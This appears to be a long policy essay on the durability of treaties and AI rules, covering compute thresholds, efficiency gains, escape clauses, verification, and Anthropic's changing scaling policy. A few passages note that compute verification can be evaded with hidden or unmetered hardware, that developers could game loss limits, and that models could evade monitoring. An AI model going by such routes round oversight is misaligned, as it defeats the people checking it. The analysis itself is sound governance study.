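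About half of the countries that withdraw from an international organisation eventually return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, in the 1980s and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, came back in 2023 and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. It returned in 2023 partly because American officials didn't want China to gain influence over global standards in their absence. UNESCO survived both absences. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals generally end an organisation, but find that losing a founding member raises the risk.

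But a member's temporary departure would do more damage to a compute cap than to UNESCO. If a leading AI power left for five years and then returned, the other members would probably have abandoned the cap long before then, or fallen too far behind for its return to help them.

These counts of exits also miss a good deal, because a government can cheat on a treaty or stop taking it seriously without leaving it.

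### Two exits from arms treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the main naval powers. Japan could have three tons for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe the treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, was 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about.

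In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, failed to get them and gave two years' notice of withdrawal. Under the treaty's terms, one country's notice ended the agreement for every country, so the limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan was a rising power, so its withdrawal doesn't fit the finding that declining countries are more likely to leave. It fits Rawls's account of a truce better, because Japan accepted the lower ratio when it was weaker and stopped accepting it when it thought it could do without the agreement. The unequal limits were also a grievance from the beginning, and years of living under them had not made them seem fair.

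The second case is the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. These mines can kill civilians for decades after a war. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave. All five border Russia and cited the growing military threat since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines to comply.

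All five countries accepted the ban for more than a decade even though Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, never joined the convention. Then the harm they might suffer from Russia's freedom to use mines grew. In the same way, Tarn might tolerate an untested rival for a long time but stop waiting for the tests once that rival came close to catching up.

The five countries faced the same threat, so they may have left close together because each reached the same conclusion separately, not because one exit prompted another. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that such clusters typically appear at times of geopolitical turmoil and that contagion is not the norm. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention.

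Neither case seems to show countries growing tired of complying. Japan cheated while it was a member and left when it felt strong enough. The five European countries had kept a costly promise, but keeping it became more dangerous.

### Help or punishment

Scholars of international law disagree about what to do when states fail to comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On compliance* that counting cases cannot establish whether states generally keep their agreements. The view that states usually comply and the view that they cheat whenever it suits them are both starting assumptions. Chayes and Chayes assume that states mean to comply.

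On their account, most failures happen because the treaty's wording is unclear, the state lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions change faster than it can adjust. If so, punishment makes little sense. Other members should instead clarify the rules, offer technical and financial help, and make everyone's conduct easier to see. They should also tolerate some noncompliance, as long as the treaty still achieves enough of its purpose.

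Supporters of this view also doubt that punishment is practical. Only powerful states can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work best against weak states. If members retaliate by breaking the treaty, they may hurt countries that complied. Under a compute cap, if China exceeded the limit and the United States did the same in response, the two would be in the race the cap was meant to prevent.

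Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but they argue that a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaties required little. States can choose treaties that they will find easy to keep, just as a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

To allow for this, they measure a treaty's "depth", which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. An American–Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level, when the United States was building none. SALT II, a later agreement, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Complying with such limits required little sacrifice from either side.

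Downs and colleagues also use a model to show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a cut of 5%. At a cut of about 37%, even permanent punishment only just deters cheating. To cut further, the countries need a penalty harsher than ending the agreement.

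The figures depend on the example, but the reasoning applies to compute. A cap slightly above what any country plans to use needs almost no enforcement, while a cap at half that level gives every government a reason to cheat. Governments could not assume that those who complied with the looser cap would also comply with the stricter one.

Both camps cite the rules on oil pollution from ships as support. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water no longer mixed with oil. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. Supporters of the managerial view stress that an inspector in port can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs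 and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

The equipment rule may be a better model for AI than a limit on conduct, because a government can count the chips in a data centre more easily than it can find out what a company did with them. The equivalent of detaining a ship might be to stop supplying chips to a country that refuses inspections. That penalty would work only against countries that can't make enough chips of their own, but the other members could impose it without breaking the cap themselves.

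Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties at the end of the Cold War cut weapons deeply with little enforcement, though the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut them anyway. They also grant that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement together. But they object that governments don't know how to produce such changes when they need them.

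The CFC-11 case complicates the argument. Downs and colleagues had described the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty because producers were willing to make most of its cuts anyway, yet some firms later found it worthwhile to break its ban on CFC-11. Measurements from outside China seem to have helped, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but only the Chinese authorities could force the factories to stop. Similarly, a government that signs a compute cap in good faith might need foreign help to find a hidden cluster and its own police to close it.

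A Hoover Institution paper on frontier AI gives reasons to think states would find lasting restraint harder with AI than with earlier technologies. Compliance is difficult to verify, each state will interpret it with its own interests in mind, and the technology's benefits make restraint unpopular. If this is right, a serious limit on AI would be a deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, and the generally good record of treaties would be weak evidence of its chances.

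### Whether escape clauses save a rule or empty it

Letting members set a costly rule aside in exceptional circumstances is one way to make it last. An escape clause lets a member suspend its duties for a time without leaving the treaty, unlike an exit clause, which lets it withdraw.

Helfer explains the dilemma for exit clauses, and much of it applies to escape clauses too. An easy exit encourages more states to join and may let them promise more, because they know they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But it also tempts them to leave whenever compliance is inconvenient, and others may then invest less in an agreement that could collapse. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or cheat when costs rise unexpectedly.

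Suppose a treaty caps compute, and the cap costs a country $2 billion in an ordinary year and $12 billion in a crisis. Under the treaty, the country can suspend the cap for a year by paying the other members a fee.

| Fee | In an ordinary year | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Suspends the cap | Suspends the cap |
| $5 billion | Complies | Suspends the cap and pays |
| $15 billion | Complies | Doesn't use the clause, and may cheat or leave |

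The lowest fee makes the treaty ineffective, because paying is always cheaper than complying. The highest fee makes the clause useless when the country most needs it. The middle fee keeps the country under the cap in ordinary years and lets it lawfully exceed the cap in a crisis. In practice, governments would not know the costs of compliance in advance and would have reason to exaggerate them.

Trade agreements come closest to the middle option. Under GATT, the postwar trade treaty, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the trading partners it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. Arms control treaties, by contrast, usually let a member leave if extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk. The member alone decides whether they have, though it has to give notice and reasons, which may embarrass it.

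The treaty counts suggest that exit clauses don't usually lead most members to leave, since most modern treaties contain one and states seldom use it. However, the low rate of exit is open to the same objection as the high rate of compliance, because members have little reason to leave a treaty that places no burden on them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend temporary flexibility and regular joint reviews, so that dissatisfied members can get changes without leaving. This is a reasonable inference from their finding that most states that leave want to bargain, but they haven't shown that such measures would have kept those states in.

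The landmine convention has no provision for temporary suspension, so Finland and its neighbours had to choose between complying and leaving. An escape clause might have kept them as members, which would have made it easier for them to resume compliance later. But it would also have let them lay mines when they expected a war, which is when the ban matters most. The convention instead requires a state that is at war when its six-month notice period for withdrawal ends to stay bound until the fighting is over.

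Suspending a compute cap is harder to undo than suspending a trade commitment, even if the escape clause sets the right penalty for using it. A country can lower a tariff after a year, with its trading partners having lost a year's sales, but a country that suspends a compute cap for a year can train a model far beyond the limit and keep it afterwards, much as the illegal foam still holds its gas. The treaty could require the country to admit inspectors throughout the suspension, so that the others at least know what it has trained. It could also require six months' notice, but this would help only if the others could use the time to talk the country out of the suspension. Otherwise, they might spend those months preparing to exceed the cap themselves.

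## Whether technical progress makes the rules dearer or emptier

A compute cap can become obsolete even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. A country could stay under the cap for years, without needing an escape clause, and still end up with far more capable models.

Most compute rules rely on a threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies to a model or its developer. A cap is a threshold that nobody may cross. Engineers count computation in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's disclosure law starts at 10²⁶.

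### How a capable model ends up below the line

Suppose Tarn's government requires its two-month test only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Tarn's latest model is just over that threshold. Tarn or a competitor could later match that model's ability with less training computation in several ways.

Better training methods are probably the most important kind of technical progress. Researchers find designs that learn more from each operation, or choose data that models learn from faster. Sastry and colleagues mention the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made training much more efficient even though its inventors had no more data or computing power than earlier researchers.

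In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model picks up much of the stronger one's ability without repeating its training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as one part of "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to save energy. Followers also save compute by copying methods the leader has already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

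A company can take a model that somebody else has released and add the abilities it wants by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of the original training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that also lists other ways to build on existing models, such as reusing parts of them or enlarging a smaller one.

A developer can also have a model do more computation when people use it, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if extra computation during use made up the difference. None of the thresholds Ansari examined, in the EU, Britain and a revoked American order, counts computation during use.

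### The arithmetic of a sixfold gain

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Part of that improvement came from larger training runs. To separate it from better methods, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family differed in size but shared a training recipe. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units whenever compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Better methods added another 0.297 units a year at the frontier, even with compute held constant. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

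e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The rates differed among the three families, so the table uses three of the possible rates to show what would happen to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (LLaMA 2) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times (LLaMA 3.1) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

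At the central rate, training a model of the same ability takes only 10²⁵ operations, the EU's lower threshold, after about 15 months. Tarn could also keep its training runs just below 10²⁶ operations and still get better models over time. After one year, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model that would have taken 5.4 × 10²⁶ the year before, well over the 10²⁶ threshold, but the model would need no test.

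The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 times a year, and they distrust the high figure from LLaMA 3.1. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but they lacked the data to check this. They left out distilled models, so distillation could lower the requirement further.

The rate may also have changed since. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting text, measured before the later stages of training. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of the speedup, so it doesn't translate directly into a new efficiency rate. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), measures of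 what the models can do haven't accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### What the statutes count, and whom they cover

The problem is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Whether California's law still applies to Anthropic depends on what the law counts and whom it covers.

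Under California's definition, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't get under the threshold by relabelling part of the training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages. If so, the figure is roughly comparable to the legal total, and most of the 2026 Claude models are below the threshold.

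However, the law covers any developer that has trained at least one model above the 10²⁶ threshold. A commenter on the same post notes that Anthropic's disclosure doesn't rule out that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. If one did, Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework, but when it releases a model below the threshold, it doesn't have to provide the report that California requires for each new frontier model. A developer that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under the law, however capable its models were.

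The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, so it probably still covers many of the Claude models that California's misses. The EU also counts compute used to improve a model before release, such as by generating synthetic data, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The EU's rule should therefore become obsolete more slowly, provided that officials notice which models to designate.

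Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. None of the four explanations would lead us to expect a company to ask for a rule that would affect it more than most of its rivals. The request does fit the unfairness explanation in one respect, because a compute threshold treats equally capable models differently. If Tarn needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for a model that Scree can train with 8 × 10²⁵, only Tarn has to wait for the test under a 10²⁶ threshold.

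### Keep the cap or lower it

A government that wants a compute cap to go on limiting ability has to lower it as methods improve. Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how fast. If developers always train at the limit, the yearly gain in ability is:

0.297 + 0.168 × ln(this year's cap / last year's cap)

| Yearly change to a cap of 10²⁶ | Cap after two years | Yearly gain in ability | Share of the usual pace |
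|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 0.30 | 54% |
| Halved | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.18 | 33% |
| Divided by six | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 0 | About 0% |

A fixed cap that everyone obeyed would thus slow progress by a little under half. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that can't do a larger training run have more reason to put their best researchers on efficiency. But efficiency research also takes computing power, so a broader limit on compute would slow that research too.

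To stop ability from rising, the government would have to divide the cap by six every year, and each reduction would restrict more organizations. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $120 million, the same ability would cost $20 million after one year, $3.3 million after two and about $560,000 after three, even if chips got no cheaper. In those three years, the organizations that could afford it would grow from a few large companies to thousands of start-ups, universities and hospitals.

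Most of these newcomers would be bound by a cap they had never agreed to. Tarn might have signed a pledge, taken part in the hearings or weighed the worst case before entering the industry. A university department that trains models to study proteins would have done none of this, and might discover that its usual work now needs a licence. Rawls's argument about good faith wouldn't apply to such newcomers, and on Levi's account their willing compliance would depend on whether they trusted the government. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute rules, but a government can't follow that advice indefinitely if it lowers the cap every year.

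Growing training budgets have the opposite effect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a company whose largest training run used 3 × 10²⁵ operations last year could exceed 10²⁶ this year. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more companies while also missing more capable models, as efficient developers stay below it. Some scholars have proposed raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier models now far exceed the current one, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs to 10²⁵.

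### If AI does the compliance work

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argued more hopefully in January 2026 that complying with a given rule should get cheaper over time, because AI systems can increasingly do the work that regulation requires. They could draft the technical documentation, summarise the training data, search logs for incidents and run many of the safety tests.

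The savings matter most to the small developers that a falling threshold would bring in. For a company that spends $3.3 million on training, the $1.25 million of staff time estimated earlier for testing and documentation adds 38% to that expense. If AI did four-fifths of the work, the bill would fall to $250,000, or about 8%. Automation could therefore make a lower threshold easier to bear. For the same reason, a legislature could delay a duty until software can perform it cheaply, and exempt small companies until then.

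Automation could also make stricter duties practical. A panel of experts advising California's governor has proposed that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A company that monitors its systems automatically would meet the shorter deadline much more easily than one that relies on an engineer to notice problems.

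But the argument holds only if paperwork and staff time make up most of the cost. For a frontier developer, the delay or the weaker model costs far more, and automating documents reduces neither cost by much. AI might shorten the test itself, but it also helps rivals catch up. If the test shrinks from two months to one while Tarn's lead shrinks from six months to three, Tarn still loses a third of its extra revenue.

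Automation also requires that the software be reliable and that regulators accept its work. Some duties are hard to automate fully. An executive who certifies a model's safety under penalty of perjury can ask an AI system to draft the certification, but she remains criminally liable for it. If a developer uses its own model to test that model's successor, a flaw the two share could go unnoticed.

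Automation also helps dishonest companies. Tarn could produce a thousand pages of plausible safety analysis overnight without changing anything about its models. An agency with twenty inspectors would need its own software to read them. So automation would make both real and token compliance cheaper, and a regulator that judged companies by their documents would see either as an improvement.

### Strain, cheating and more rivals

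The strain explanation depends on which burden falls, and automation reduces the routine one, which large developers could already bear. Under a fixed cap, developers can still make lawful progress at about half the usual pace by improving their methods. A cap that falls sixfold each year removes that progress too. Researchers would have to work harder every year just to maintain current capabilities, with no foreseeable end date. The falling cap, which best preserves its purpose, is therefore also the most likely to strain the companies under it.

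A single cut may set a company back less than it seems. On Ho and colleagues' figures, halving the size of a training run lowers ability by 0.116 units, or about two and a half months of frontier progress. Using the three families separately gives a range of about two to three months. ChinaTalk similarly argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and fall behind less than people expect. A company that overestimates the loss may resist a cap it could tolerate.

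By the same calculation, if Tarn secretly doubled the computation in a training run, it would gain about two and a half months on its rivals, worth $250 million at $100 million a month. When the cap is 10²⁶, the extra computation costs $120 million, which leaves a profit of $130 million. Two years later, when the cap is 2.8 × 10²⁴, the extra computation costs $3.3 million and the profit is about $247 million. If the fine is $1.5 billion, the chance of a penalty must therefore rise from about 9% to 16% to deter Tarn.

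Violations also get harder to detect, because a run one thirty-sixth the size needs fewer chips and less electricity, and could fit into an ordinary data centre. Slower detection weakens the threat that rivals will stop complying in return. A fixed cap has less of this problem, because breaking it still takes a very large cluster.

A falling cap also gives the agency more companies to watch. In the earlier example, eight developers had a 34% chance of at least one serious violation in a year. If the cap covered 80 companies with the same individual risk, the chance would be 98%. Most of the new companies would be too weak to threaten Tarn, but Tarn's managers would keep hearing that somebody had cheated. If they comply only while others do, publishing how far behind the frontier each violator is might help.

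When leading developers slow down, followers have fewer new models to learn from and fewer proven methods to copy, so the leaders lose less ground than they otherwise would. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, an unregulated follower threatens Tarn less than an unregulated equal would. But the estimate depends on followers being unable to make the same discoveries themselves, and they may become able to as AI does more of the research.

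### Rules based on what a model can do

The most direct remedy is to make a duty depend on a model's abilities instead of the computation used to train it. The duty might apply, for example, once a model can carry out a cyberattack without help or do a certain share of an AI researcher's work. The rule would then still cover such a model even if better training methods reduced the computation needed to train it.

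Several companies now favour some version of this. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants authorities to be able to stop the training or release of models above certain capability levels if safeguards are missing. He also suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to develop further capabilities. The wait would close the gap that opened when Tarn began using untested models internally.

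Before training starts, Tarn knows how much computation it will use, but it can only test the model's abilities afterwards, when someone could already steal the model or misuse it inside the company. Computation is also simple to count, whereas a test result depends on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. A company that wants to avoid a duty has an incentive to make its model look weaker than it is.

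OpenAI has proposed using a measure that is available earlier, pretraining loss, which is also expressed as perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

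Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from trial and reward, can raise ability without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with ability scored on Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
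| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. It would also have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe if the rewards are badly designed. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover would welcome a loss limit but prefer other ways of slowing development, partly because companies could game it. Companies also train and measure on different data, so a loss of 0.89 may not mean the same thing at different companies.

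Kaplan prefers a mixture of ability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and external auditors based at the companies. A mixture is harder to game than one number, but it is also harder for a court to apply and makes it easier for a company to argue that the regulator has judged it unfairly.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases where none had happened. A regulator could use such a signal to decide where to look, but a company could fairly complain if the regulator stopped its work because of that signal alone. The index also gives each model a single score, although some models are much better at coding than at interpreting images. A model that is dangerous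 in one field could therefore have an unremarkable overall score.

The testers also need to be independent. A METR employee told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The governor's panel has suggested that state officials might assign auditors instead.

### Updating the numbers and checking the chips

A legislature that keeps a compute threshold can schedule regular revisions. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change the Act's threshold, but sets no formula for doing so. A formula would give companies warning and leave less room for lobbying, but it could be badly wrong. After two years, a threshold adjusted for a twentyfold yearly gain would be one twenty-fifth of one adjusted for a fourfold gain, and both rates come from the same study. Companies that knew the date of the next reduction might also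 rush to finish large runs before it.

If officials set the new threshold themselves, they need data that companies regard as secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said the evidence could speed up other developers. A regulator could see such evidence in confidence, but outsiders would then have to trust the threshold without seeing the evidence behind it.

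Someone has to check whatever number the rules use, but Ansari finds that existing rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. Cloud providers' billing records can already help verify those figures, and software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. These results come from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a company trying to hide its work.

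Meters inside the chips would be harder to fool, but chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and about four more years to deploy enough of them. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year for five and a half years, the shortest time this would take, the computation needed to match today's ability would fall by a factor of about 19,000. Nobody can know whether the trend will last that long, but even a much slower one would leave many old, unmetered chips able to do what only a frontier cluster can do now.

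Regulators could also monitor how people use models after training. Of the 20 methods for doing this that Ansari assessed, 15 rely on technology that large providers already operate. They work best when the provider cooperates, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between developing new AI, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. California's panel has similarly recommended requiring companies to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Such disclosures would show a regulator when Tarn was devoting much of its compute to building a successor, even if no single training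 run crossed a threshold. The main weakness is that auditors may not know about all of a company's compute. As methods improve, a hidden cluster needs fewer chips to do forbidden work, so auditors would have to account for ever smaller amounts of hardware.

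## Whether AI companies kept costly promises without a law

Since 2023 AI companies have also written rules for themselves. No court enforces these promises, so they are a useful test of the four explanations. A company that only weighed gains against penalties would have no fines to fear, so it would keep a promise only while it was cheap or good for its reputation. A strained company would drop the promises that kept it from its main goal. A conditional cooperator would keep even expensive promises until competitors refused to do the same. The unfairness explanation applies less here, because a company that sets its own rules has no regulator to resent.

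### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House about testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

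| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company reported its models' abilities, which also helps to advertise them. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no such models and mostly passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

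Good security is expensive, so these results fit the view that companies keep the cheap promises. But a company may protect its weights well and say little about it. The researchers counted a lack of public information as failure, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

The study also covers only one date, so it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling, or whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, the commitments were what Downs and colleagues would call shallow, at least for the companies that scored best.

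### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to stop work could cost far more. Anthropic made one in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy described AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each required. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

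The policy's escape clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Careless competitors are much more common than imminent catastrophes, so from then on the promise depended on how rivals behaved.

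Many outsiders still thought Anthropic's policy was firm. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Anthropic also loosened smaller parts of the policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped a duty in March 2025 to design the tests for each new level in advance. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it shortened the list of insiders that its security had to withstand. It gave a technical reason each time, and some were good. For example, testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve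 their methods. An inspector who counted only violations would have missed these changes.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's main argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore reacting to what it expected competitors to do, as a company in an assurance problem might, rather than to a particular release by one of them.

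Companies also could not provide some safeguards on their own. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed such protection, but they had moved slowly.

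Tests for dangerous abilities had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which was inconclusive too. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

This ambiguity mattered because a clear sign of danger could force the company to stop. Suppose Tarn had promised to pause whenever a model crossed a danger threshold, and a pause would cost $300 million. If the evidence were evenly balanced, its managers would have a strong reason to decide that the model was just below the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this perverse incentive as another justification for the change.

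Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Nothing suggests that the decision was dishonest, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But outsiders had no good way to check a judgement that saved the company from further obligations.

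### What version 3.0 kept and added

Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections, which the company said it had introduced at reasonable cost, include filters on the model's answers and controls on who gets access. Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy and a channel for employees to report violations anonymously. Security strong enough to stop theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

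Anthropic's new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. One goal, due by January 2027, was to find weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October. Anthropic graded itself, but the result suggests that a company may work hard towards a voluntary goal that doesn't require it to delay a model.

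Anthropic's commitments to delay models now depend on its competitors. Its policy has three such commitments, and the first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
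| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

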